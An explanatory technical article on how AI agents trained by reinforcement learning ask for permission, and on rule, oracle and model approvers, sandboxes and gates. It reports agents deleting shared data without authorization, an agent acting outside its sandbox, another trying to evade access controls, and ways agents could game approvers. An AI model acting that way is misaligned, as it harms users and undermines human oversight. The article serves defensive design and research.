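# Permission requests and simulated approvers in reinforcement learning for AI agents

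## Reinforcement learning for agents and the option to ask

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a task repeatedly, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that the behavior that led to better scores becomes more likely. Some of the actions an agent can take are risky, and some are unauthorized. One way to handle these is a permission request, an action in which the agent asks for authorization to do a specific thing before doing it. The approver is the rule, model or person that answers the request.

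*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an example of the problem. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version-control system, a branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, and it can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on a server that the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

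### How an agent learns from its attempts

An agent works in a loop, which Wolfe describes in the primer *Agentic RL*. The model writes text until the text contains a tool call. The software around the model then pauses it, runs the call, and appends the result to the text the model can read, and the model continues. The agent can therefore change both the running text and the state of whatever its tools reach, such as files, databases, and servers. For example, listing the branches of a repository only adds text, while deleting a branch also changes the server.

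A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. When it ends, a checker scores it, and the score is the reward. The checker may be a set of tests, a program that inspects the final state, or a second model that reads the transcript. The reward often comes late. In the machine-learning tasks of *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), it arrives only after the rollout ends, perhaps after dozens of exchanges with the tools, which makes it hard to work out which step earned it. In the policy update that follows, the training software changes the model's weights. (A model's "policy" is the way it chooses its actions.) The software masks out whatever the tools returned, so only text the model produced counts in this update.

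The commonest recipe compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. Its name is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the central formula. For each task the software samples $N$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and assigns rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

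Training raises the probability of that rollout's text if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Another term penalizes drift from a reference model.

Suppose the branch task gets four rollouts and a checker that awards 1 if no old branches remain on the user's machine and 0 otherwise. Rollout A deletes the old local branches. Rollout B also deletes the team's old branches on the server. Rollout C deletes the local ones and asks before touching the server. Rollout D hits an error and stops. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so A, B and C each receive an advantage of about +0.58 and D receives −1.73. The update reinforces B as strongly as A and C, even though B deleted colleagues' work without asking. If D had also succeeded, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

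PPO is an alternative to GRPO in which a second network estimates how well a rollout is going. Wolfe notes that the developers of GLM-5.2 moved to PPO because long tasks split into pieces of very uneven length. The choice of method does not matter much for permission requests, because a request is text like any other under both methods and becomes more or less frequent according to the rewards of the rollouts that contain it.

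### Why training is risky in itself

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by exploring, which includes taking actions that nobody anticipated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore insists that the agent train against a sandboxed copy of the site, a mock back end or a dry-run mode, never the live system. An agent training on the live system could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." In the guide's sequence of stages, human confirmation appears only in production, so if the agent asks for permission during training, something other than a person has to reply.

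A sandbox also keeps the comparison between rollouts fair. Wolfe explains that each rollout needs its own isolated environment, since rollouts that share one can interfere with each other. If the four branch rollouts above ran on one server, the first to delete the old branches would leave none for the other three to find.

Developers do not always follow this rule strictly. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), each rollout has its own sandboxed browser, which keeps stale cookies and crashes from spreading between attempts, but the agents train on live websites. The phone maker vivo trained a phone-operating agent on hundreds of physical phones with signed-in accounts, according to its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026). The company argues that simulators fail to reproduce the CAPTCHAs, pop-ups and account states that break agents in real use. *The Missing Half* (2026) reports that several open-source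 repositories for training coding models include no sandbox.

Sandboxes also sometimes fail to contain agents. During the training described in *Let It Flow* (2025), an agent at Alibaba took actions outside its intended sandbox that no task had called for. The company first learned of them from its own security alerts. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its training infrastructure, lists damage to the execution environment and to other tasks sharing it among the risks its engineers encountered in production.

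### Letting it run, blocking it, or letting the agent ask

Once the agent has written the command that deletes the server's branches, the environment can simply let it run. In a sandbox this does no harm and shows the developers what the agent would do. But the agent gets no signal that anything was wrong unless the reward penalizes the deletion, and on a live server the branches would be lost.

The environment can also block the command silently, which prevents the action without giving the agent a way to ask for it. The safety system on vivo's phones works broadly like this during training. It audits every action and stops those involving money, private data or prohibited content. This is a sensible way to protect the phones, but it teaches the agent poorly for two reasons. First, the user may have wanted the server cleaned, in which case the agent can neither finish the job nor find out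 that it was allowed to. Second, if another command deletes the same branches, a checker that tests whether they are gone will score that workaround above a rollout that stopped at the block. DeepSeek's engineers saw an agent try to get around access controls soon after they introduced them, though this one incident does not establish that blocking in general teaches evasion.

Anthropic's auto mode is a gentler version, used in deployment rather than training. A classifier, which is a model that labels each proposed action as allowed or blocked, would stop the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant something narrower. The agent receives the refusal, a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the human. *Running auto mode in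 production* (Vorwerck, 2026) announced that auto mode is now Claude Code's default.

The agent's remaining option is to ask. It names the branches and the server, proposes deleting the branches, and waits. If the user says yes, it can finish the task, and if the user says no, it can still clean up the local branches. Asking interrupts the user, but unlike the other two responses, it allows for both of the things the user might have meant.

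Some evidence suggests that agents overstep their authorization less often when they ask the user first. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four finished models on 286 office, coding and household tasks, 6,864 runs in all, and recorded whether the agent did something the user had not authorized. The agent did so in 14.0% of the runs in which it consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent had asked. The comparison is observational, so the agents may already have been more careful in the runs where they asked. The result also depends on the simulated user, a language model with near-scripted instructions to refuse any proposal outside the authorization. A real user may refuse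 less reliably.

Agents also do not necessarily ask when they have the option. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action, and in the other, it had to carry out the task with tools and could send the user a structured question at any time. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differ in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unknown, but a model that recommends asking when it judges an action evidently cannot be relied on to ask when carrying out the task itself.

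### Permission requests and clarification questions

"Ask" has covered two different things so far. An agent asks a clarification question to get a fact it needs for the task. It makes a permission request to get authorization, and it may already know what to do and how. Pochampally's examples are "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" and "May I permanently delete this file?"

Permission can be seen as a fact about what the user wants, but it differs from other missing facts in who can supply it. The agent may learn which branches are stale from a colleague, a log file or a commit history, but of these only a colleague in charge of the server could authorize the deletion. Searching further will often turn up a missing fact but never missing authority. One question can sometimes settle both, as in the branch case, where "did you mean the server too?" is a question about meaning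 and a yes would also give the agent authority. Zhang and colleagues write, in describing their test environment, that an agent's ability to delete files does not grant it permission to delete them.

Agents often ask for more than permission. Of 227 questions that agents put to the user in Pochampally's tests, 120 were permission requests that a yes would fully answer. The other 107 offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined permission with a request for information. People also disagree about what the agent should do. Three annotators agreed moderately on whether it should act or hold back (a chance-corrected score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on which of four responses was right (0.44).

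Still, designers can build the two as separate actions, as vivo did for the agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*. The agent uses `clarify` when the instruction leaves something out, and `call_user` when a step has a consequence that the agent has no right to accept for the user, such as a payment or a deletion. `call_user` resembles a permission request, but it hands control of the phone to the user instead of waiting for approval. The agent learned when to use each action from worked examples, before reinforcement learning. The published reward is based on task progress and on using few steps, with no separate term for asking.

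Most published experiments that use reinforcement learning to train agents to ask questions teach them to ask for missing information. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight training environments around a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The agent learns to uncover the user's intent or travel preferences, or to guess what the user is thinking of, and none of the eight environments is about authorization. Work that trains agents about authority tends not to train them to ask for permission. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes an agent for using a powerful tool too early, but the agent decides on its own when to escalate. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) likewise aims to make agents propose fewer unnecessary high-authority actions. In *Learning When to Act or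 Refuse* (2026), the agent's alternative to acting is to refuse rather than ask for permission.

Much of the evidence about permission therefore has to come from results about clarification, which call for caution because a missing fact usually affects the task score. *StateAlign* (2026) ends a rollout with zero reward if the agent tries to execute before it has obtained the information it needs. Rollouts that asked score higher than rollouts that guessed, so the group comparison reinforces asking. Even without such a rule, an agent that books a flight for the wrong date fails the task.

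An agent can act without authorization and still receive full marks, as rollout B did in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark around this possibility. Each task comes with an "authorization contract" made up of the instruction, the criteria for completion, and a list of actions outside the authorization. They score completion and overstepping separately. For the branches, the criterion might be that no stale branches remain on the user's machine, and the list would include deleting branches from the shared server. A single run can meet the criterion and also delete from the server. Of 6,327 runs that completed their task, 1,209 (19.1%) also overstepped, and across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software, the completion rate was not correlated with the rate of overstepping. Penalizing visible damage would address only part of the problem, since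 36.6% of the overstepping occurred in tasks where the unauthorized act caused no direct safety or privacy harm.

Some of these problems are easy to fix by writing the rule down, because models mostly follow explicit rules. The three models that Pochampally tested on explicit policies scored between 97.3% and 100%. The rule "Never delete branches on the server without asking" would probably have prevented the branches from being deleted. It is harder when the agent must infer what it may do from a short, vague instruction, because it then has to learn from training what the instruction leaves out.

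That raises two questions. The first is how to reward asking, since the task score alone may not depend on whether the agent asks. Too small a penalty for requests can lead the agent to ask about everything, and too large a penalty trains it never to ask. The second question is whether a scripted approver can stand in for a person. Wolfe quotes a team whose training run started 512 containers in parallel at every iteration. If each of those rollouts made a single permission request, a human approver would have to answer 512 prompts before the first model update. A program can answer them all at once, and with perfect consistency if it has a hidden list of what the task allows. The user with the old branches has no such list, and may not have thought about the server until the agent asked.

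## How a permission request works inside an environment

A permission request is a tool call whose result comes from an approver. The exchange takes five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action and states its target, its scope and the reason for it.
2. The environment pauses the rollout and passes the request to the approver.
3. The approver approves or refuses, or the time for answering runs out.
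4. After an approval, the environment runs the action and returns its output. After a refusal, it returns the refusal and adds one to a running count. After a timeout, it reports that no answer came and leaves the action undone.
5. The environment ends the rollout if the count has reached a limit. Otherwise the agent carries on with the task.

The policy update excludes tool output, which includes the approver's answer. Training therefore changes how the agent asks for permission and what it does next, but does not teach it to imitate the approver.

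Deployed coding tools have the best-documented versions of this exchange. Their documentation describes how the parts fit together but includes no experiments comparing how well different designs train an agent, so any lesson for training is an inference.

### The branch example, step by step

Suppose the user asks the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent finds three of them both on the user's machine and on the shared server. It deletes the local copies. Before touching the server, it submits this request:

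```
action:  git push origin --delete login-fix search-v1 old-api
target:  three branches on the team's shared server
scope:   these three branches, this time only
reason:  You asked me to clean up old branches. These three have had
         no new commits for a year, but your colleagues may need them.
```

The environment's log of the rollout might then look like this:

| Step | Event | Old branches on the server |
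|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the branches on the machine and on the server. | 3 |
| 2 | The agent deletes the three local copies. | 3 |
| 3 | The agent submits the request, and the environment pauses. | 3 |
| 4 | The approver refuses, because a colleague still uses `search-v1`. | 3 |
| 5 | The agent submits a new request for `login-fix` and `old-api` only. | 3 |
| 6 | The approver approves that command for one use. | 3 |
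| 7 | The environment runs the command and returns Git's output. | 1 |
| 8 | The agent reports what it deleted and what it left alone. | 1 |

Almost every step here could work differently. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 production systems pause the agent so that a person can approve an action, while only five of the papers propose a way of doing so. The survey sorts the designs along six dimensions:

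| Dimension | Designs in the survey |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command, a batch of actions, a whole plan, a change to a file, or wider permissions |
| How much one decision covers | One command, one tool call, one plan, one session, or an amount that varies with risk |
| What triggers the pause | Every action, a sandbox boundary, a high estimated risk, a known dangerous pattern, the user's own rules, or low confidence on the agent's part |
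| Which answers are possible | Yes or no, yes or no with memory, editing the action, graded levels of approval, or approval with comments |
| What keeps prompts rare | Remembered approvals, a sandbox, risk screening, approving plans, approving sessions, or skipping approval altogether |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, the command with its risk explained, the changed lines of a file, a plan, or a summary that expands |

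A typical permission prompt in production shows one raw command and lets the user answer yes, no, or yes to all such commands from now on. Prompts for approving a plan or a file edit are less common and show more, such as the plan itself or the changed lines.

The survey relies on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material while a second spot-checked it, so the counts are approximate. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but that is less true now that Claude Code uses auto mode by default.

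### What the request contains

An approver can only judge what the request shows. The Agent Client Protocol is a common message format between coding agents and the programs in which people use them, such as code editors. Under the current version of the protocol's *Tool Calls*, a request identifies the proposed tool call and lists the possible answers. The draft second version adds a title, an optional explanation and an optional structured description of the operation. A description of a command must include the command itself and the full path of the folder in which it would run. The folder matters in the branch example because `origin` is a nickname that can refer to a different server in each repository.

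Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also includes a reason in its permission requests. When a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, the agent marks it as requiring escalated permissions and fills in a `justification` field with a short question for the user, such as whether to download and install a project's dependencies. It can also propose a rule that would approve similar commands in the future.

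A reason helps a busy person decide, but the agent wrote it, and it may be wrong or one-sided. In the branch example, the approver would rely on the agent's claim that nobody had touched the three branches for a year. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the input to auto mode's classifier to keep it from leading the classifier to a bad decision. The risk is probably greater in training. If approvals lead to higher rewards, the update reinforces whatever wording obtains them, accurate or not. An environment can limit this by filling in the target and scope from the command and leaving only the reason to the agent.

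### What triggers a request

In the worked example, the agent chose to ask, but in many tools the software produces the prompt automatically. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, pauses for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. The agent writes the delete command as it would if there were no prompt. The prompt protects the user, but the agent has made no request that training could reinforce.

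Codex keeps the agent within a fixed boundary and has it write requests for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. With the usual settings, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A stricter policy, `untrusted`, lets only known-safe read operations run without approval. Under `never`, the agent cannot ask for approval and has to do what it can within the sandbox.

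A boundary does not depend on the model's judgment, and it can spare the user many prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a boundary is based on technical risk, which is only loosely related to what the user has authorized. Under Codex's usual settings, deleting branches on the server requires the network and therefore approval, which is the right result. But Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only. Git records local branches there, so deleting the local copies would need approval too, even though the user plainly asked for that.

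At the other extreme, the agent alone decides whether to ask. Under the Agent Client Protocol, an agent "may" request permission before it runs a tool, so an agent that never asks still complies. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's Agent Framework supports having the agent refer an action to a person when its own confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence is an imperfect guide to when to ask, since an agent can be confident that it has found the right branches and still have no authority to delete them.

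For training, the choice depends on what the developers want the agent to learn. With a boundary, the agent can learn to write a clear request and handle the answer. It can learn when a request is needed only if it is able to take some actions without asking.

### Answers, edits and timeouts

The Agent Client Protocol defines four kinds of answer: `allow_once`, `allow_always`, `reject_once` and `reject_always`. The reply can also report that the user has cancelled the work in progress. The draft second version allows further outcomes and adds a safety rule that an agent must not treat an unrecognized outcome as approval.

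Some systems also let the approver edit the action. Wang and colleagues report that LangChain, a software library for building agents, lets the approver approve, edit or reject an action. In the branch example, the approver could have removed `search-v1` from the command at step 4, which would have made the second request unnecessary. Edits complicate training, though, because the rollout would end with the right branches deleted and earn a full reward, and the update would then reinforce the agent's original, overly broad request. An environment that allows edits should probably record how much the approver had to change.

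An approved action can still fail. Rivet's *Approvals*, the documentation for a system that runs agents in virtual machines, explains that a response of `accepted` means only that the decision reached the waiting agent software. The server might still reject the deletion because the user's account lacks permission to delete branches. An environment needs to return both the approver's decision and the result of the command, or the agent may report that it has deleted branches that are still there.

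Sometimes a permission request gets no answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent, the reviewer, answers Codex's requests in place of the user. If the reviewer runs out of time, the action does not run, but Codex reports the timeout separately from a refusal and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is unsafe. The action also does not run if the reviewer fails in another way, such as by giving an answer that the software cannot parse.

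If the environment reported every timeout as a refusal during training, the agent would learn from a slow approver that certain actions were forbidden, even though nobody had considered them. If it treated a timeout as approval, the agent could get approval by asking when nobody was there to answer.

Developers also have to decide how long a request should wait for an answer. Rivet sets no expiry on individual requests, so they stay pending until someone answers or the session ends, with an overall limit of about 24.8 days. This suits users who may be away for days. In training, however, a single waiting rollout would occupy its sandbox and delay its whole group, because the software cannot compute the advantages until every rollout has a reward. A scripted approver avoids the delay by answering immediately, but an agent that has only received instant answers has not practiced handling unanswered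 requests. Developers could provide that practice by inserting occasional timeouts.

### One action or a standing grant

An approval can cover one action, or it can be a standing grant that also covers a class of later actions. According to a copy of Codex's documentation hosted by Mintlify, a user can accept an operation once, accept identical operations for the rest of the session, or add a rule so that similar commands never need approval again.

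These rules match a command by its opening words. Suppose that, at step 6, the approver had accepted a standing rule for commands beginning `git push origin --delete`. The approver was looking at two stale branches, but the rule would let the agent delete any branch on the server, including `search-v1`, which the approver had just refused to let it delete. A rule for `git push` would also let the agent overwrite colleagues' work.

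OpenAI recommends narrow rules for this reason. Approving `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, is much safer than approving `python`, which can run nearly anything. According to OpenAI's rules documentation, rule authors can also list examples of commands that should and should not match, to check that the rule covers what they intended. When a user enters auto mode, Anthropic drops standing rules known to permit arbitrary code, such as blanket access to the command line. Otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier.

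Standing grants tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that production systems most often reduce prompts by remembering approvals, and that only two systems let users narrow an earlier approval. Users may also be unable to make a refusal permanent. In a feature request headed *ACP*, a user complained that the coding tool Cursor offered `allow_always` but not `reject_always`, so people had to refuse an unwanted tool again at every call.

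A grant can also remain in force after the facts that justified it change. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define a grant as part of the user's authority, delegated to an agent under stated conditions, and warn that those conditions can change while the agent is still working. If a colleague resumed work on the `old-api` branch an hour after the approval, a delayed deletion would destroy the new work. The environment could guard against this by recording the branch's latest commit with the approval and asking again if it changed.

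OpenAI's procedure for overruling its reviewer is much narrower. If Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In training, a standing grant has to end with the rollout, because otherwise later attempts at the same task would have an advantage over earlier ones. If the reward includes a fixed penalty for each request, the agent minimizes its penalty by asking once for the widest possible grant. A simulated approver that approves broad requests as readily as narrow ones would encourage this.

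### Reasons for refusal and limits on refusals

A refusal can come without a reason. For example, the documented reply in the Agent Client Protocol contains only the option the user selected. If the agent had received only a "no" at step 4, it could not have known whether the approver objected to one branch, to all three, or to touching the server at all.

Codex returns the reviewer's reasoning along with three instructions. The agent must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround or indirect means. It may continue with a "materially safer alternative". If it has none, it should stop and ask the user. The second request in the branch example follows these instructions because it leaves out the branch that caused the refusal, whereas deleting the same three branches through the server's web interface would be a forbidden workaround.

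Explaining a refusal makes it more useful to the agent but also reveals information. If the approver in training bases its explanations on a hidden list of what the task allows, an agent could submit broad requests just to learn what is on the list, and the task score would not discourage this. Less specific explanations would reduce the problem but make it harder for the agent to find an acceptable alternative.

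The environment also needs a rule for an agent that keeps asking. Auto-review interrupts Codex's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive refusals. Claude Code's auto mode has a limit of 20 refusals per session, however far apart they are. If the reviewer refused one action in every 50, evenly spaced, Codex would never reach its limit, while Claude Code would stop after 1,000 reviews.

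When Claude Code runs without an interface, auto mode has no user to ask when it reaches the limit on refusals, so it ends the process. A training environment usually has no user to ask either. A rollout that ends before the agent has finished the task will normally score zero, so the limit in effect penalizes refused requests. An agent that deletes the server's branches without asking is never refused, so it avoids that penalty. To avoid favoring that agent, the environment also has to catch or penalize the unauthorized deletion.

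### Enforcing the gate or leaving the path open

An environment can enforce the gate, so that an action that needs approval cannot run until approval is given. It can also leave an open path, where the agent is supposed to ask but can act without asking.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents that help with online orders or flight bookings. A language model plays the customer, and the agent works from a written policy and a set of database tools. Before the agent cancels an order, changes a booking or makes any similar change to a record, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

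The tools do not enforce this rule. The function that exchanges items in an order checks that the order exists, that the store has delivered it, that the new items are available and that a gift card has enough money on it. Whether the customer agreed appears only in the description that the agent reads. The score does not cover it either. Yao and colleagues compute it as

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

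where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent told the customer everything required. An agent that returns a water bottle without asking can therefore receive full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. A third factor, equal to 1 only if a yes came before every change, would close the gap, though some program or model would have to recognize the yes.

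τ-bench scores are therefore limited evidence of whether an agent asks permission. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents by reinforcement learning to work with users over several exchanges, lists user confirmation among the demands of τ-bench's tasks and evaluates its models on the benchmark. A higher score means that more conversations ended with the right database and the right information, but not necessarily that the agent asked more often before making changes. The scores are also flawed because, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, some of the original's tasks are still impossible to solve or have no single correct outcome.

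τ-bench's rule also differs from the branch example in two ways. It applies to every change, including one that the customer has just described in full, so the agent has to remember to ask but need not judge whether authority is missing. And the simulated customer sees only the conversation, never the tool calls. The yes therefore approves the agent's description of the change, and the agent could go on to do something else. A request that contains the actual command, in an environment that runs only that command, rules this out.

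Enforcing the gate protects whatever lies behind it, but can hide what the agent would have done otherwise. In the earlier example, rollout B deleted the server's branches without asking, while rollout C asked first. If a gate automatically turns B's command into a permission prompt and the approver refuses both requests, the server stays intact in both rollouts. A checker that inspects the final state would then score them equally, although only C chose to ask. Without an enforced gate, B's deletion goes through and the checker can detect it.

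An open path is useful only if the reward penalizes what B does there. The path must also lead somewhere harmless, such as a mock server with copies of the branches. Developers cannot assume this containment will hold, since the Alibaba agent acted outside its sandbox.

An environment can enforce the gate and still record whether the agent asked first or just tried the command. This catches rollout B without letting it delete anything. But an agent trained this way may learn to try first and ask only when something blocks it, which is destructive when there is no gate. Developers could test for this after training by removing the gate in a sealed sandbox and counting how often the agent still asks.

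Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should examine both how an agent behaves and what unauthorized effects remain possible. For example, an agent might leave a server alone in every test while holding a password that would let it delete everything there. Permission requests may not offer protection either. Rivet describes approval under the Agent Client Protocol as advisory and relies on the virtual machine's permissions as the security boundary. By default, its software approves every request automatically and keeps no record of it, so a developer would have to change that setting to count an agent's requests.

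Even a strictly enforced gate doesn't cover every risky action in deployment. OpenAI notes that Auto-review only evaluates requests to cross a boundary. Codex can edit files in the project folder without approval, so it could overwrite a day of the user's unsaved changes there without triggering a review. The model has to decide whether to ask first, and it gets no practice making that decision in a training environment that gates every risky action.

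## Approvers built from rules and models

From the delete command in the branch example, an approver can tell that three branches would disappear from a server, but not whether anyone asked for that. The environment can also supply the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls, the results of those calls, or its own hidden record of what the task authorizes. Each kind of evidence settles something different:

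| Evidence | What the approver can judge from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The command | What the agent proposes to delete | Whether the user wants it deleted |
| The user's messages | Whether "clean up old branches" covers the server | Which branches are old |
| The agent's earlier tool calls | Whether the agent looked up each branch's history | What the history showed |
| The results of those calls | When somebody last changed each branch | Whether a colleague still needs it |
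| The hidden record | Whether the task authorizes each deletion | Whether a real user would agree with the record |

Even the whole conversation may not show what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs whatever steps the project's Makefile defines. The clean step deletes only the build folder in one project but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another, and an approver that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

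Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a model approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, the software restores the snapshot. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also destroys a file, and on 102 safe versions with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, an approver that read the full dialogue let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With the report, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%.

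In another test, the model predicted a command's effects from the code instead of observing them. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, apparently because the predictions left too much uncertainty to approve them.

Training environments suit this method because each rollout already has its own sandbox. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. But the report covers only what happens inside the container. With the network off, an attempt to delete branches on the shared server would appear as a failed connection, so the environment would need a mock server that it could also restore. Even a complete report shows only what a command does, not whether the user authorized it.

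### Rule approvers

A rule approver compares each request with patterns that somebody wrote in advance. OpenAI (2026) published some of the rules its own staff use with Codex. One lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, and another lets it inspect, but not alter, the company's server clusters. The network rules name domains that are always allowed and domains that are always blocked, and an unfamiliar domain requires approval. A rule approver for the branch task could be just as short:

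```
git branch -d *              approve   (deletes a local branch)
git push origin --delete *   refuse    (deletes a branch on the server)
anything else                pass to another approver
```

Such an approver takes almost no compute to run, because it compares strings and doesn't call a model. It also gives the same answer whenever an agent submits the same command, so any difference in reward between two rollouts comes from what the agent did.

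The rules fail when the right answer depends on something outside the command. If the user had asked for a cleanup "including the server", the second rule would refuse what the user wanted. If the user had said to leave `old-api` alone, the first rule would still approve deleting the local copy. Adding more patterns would not help, because the same command can be right under one user's instructions and wrong under another's.

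Rules also miss harm that isn't visible in the command's text. On the tasks with destructive tools, Wu and colleagues tested CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules and sends unresolved cases to a model. With CARE, harm occurred in 69.6% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approver. CARE blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins of these tasks, mainly because it rarely blocked anything.

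People often write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as any command that starts with `python`. A developer who copied users' rules into a training environment would get an approver that approves nearly every request.

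### Oracle approvers

An oracle approver consults the environment's hidden record instead of a list of patterns. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote records of this kind for 128 prompts and used them to grade auto mode. An approver could also use these records to answer permission requests in training.

Their prompts ask an agent to delete stale branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. One asks it to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in a particular queue. The record authorizes every job that matches the ticket, the owner and the queue, and everything else must survive. If $A$ is the set of authorized targets and $T$ is the set of targets that an action would affect, the oracle's rule is

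$$\text{approve} \iff T \subseteq A$$

In the branch example, $A$ might contain `login-fix` and `old-api`. The agent's first request also includes `search-v1`, so the oracle refuses it. The second request names only the two authorized branches, so the oracle approves it. Measured against the record, this approver has a catch rate of 100% and a false refusal rate of zero.

Working out $T$ can be the hard part. The delete command lists its branches by name, but a script might choose them while it runs. Ji and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus, read each session and judge what every action affected and whether that was authorized. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. A training environment could avoid relying on a model by comparing the sandbox's state before and after the action, as Caper does.

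Writing $A$ also requires judgment. Ji and colleagues worded each request in several ways, ranging from an explicit command to a hint such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and gave every version the same authorized targets. Some users who gave that hint would want the job cancelled, while others would want someone to look at it first. The oracle gives the same answer every time, so an agent trained on it learns the designer's reading of the hint.

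How an oracle treats a request the designer forgot to cover also depends on whether its records list what is authorized or what is not. Ji and colleagues list what is authorized, so an oracle built from their records would refuse the request. The authorization contracts that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their benchmark list what is outside the authorization, so an oracle built from them would approve it.

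Some organizations have already written their permissions as formal policies, which a program called a policy engine can apply as the oracle. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, collected 1,594 requests from public examples for two such engines, OpenFGA and Cedar. In one, Diana asks to view an expense she submitted. The engine allows it because the policy lets submitters edit an expense and lets editors view it. In another, Bob owns a document and asks to view the folder that contains it. The engine denies the request because owning the document gives him no right to the folder. The engines decide such cases exactly, but they cannot decide a request when the only statement of authority is "clean up old branches".

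### A hybrid in which a model describes the action and a rule decides

A model can read a vague instruction, and a fixed rule gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, combine the two. For each proposed tool call, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
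- Is the risk of irreversible harm or of disclosing private data high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a prerequisite, as optional support, or not at all?
- Does the user's request justify the specific inputs, such as the recipient of a payment?

A program then goes through nine rules in order and applies the first one that matches:

| Order | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
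| 1 | The user wants no action | Deny |
| 2 | The goal is incomprehensible | Deny |
| 3 | The tool does not serve the goal | Deny |
| 4 | The request does not justify the inputs | Deny |
| 5 | The goal is ambiguous and the risk is high | Deny |
| 6 | The risk is high and the tool is only optional support | Deny |
| 7 | The risk is low | Allow |
| 8 | The goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite | Allow |
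| 9 | Anything else, including unreadable output from the model | Deny |

For the deletion on the server, the model would probably label the user as wanting an action, the goal as ambiguous, the risk as high, the tool as direct and the inputs as fitting the request. Rule 5 would then deny the call. Ma and colleagues designed that rule to send the agent back to the user for clarification. The local copies are easier to restore, so the model might rate the risk of deleting them as low, and rule 7 would allow the deletion.

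This makes a refusal easy to trace. If the system wrongly denies a deletion, the developer can see whether the model misjudged the risk or a rule was too strict. The nine rules never mention branches or payments, so they cover every task in the tests.

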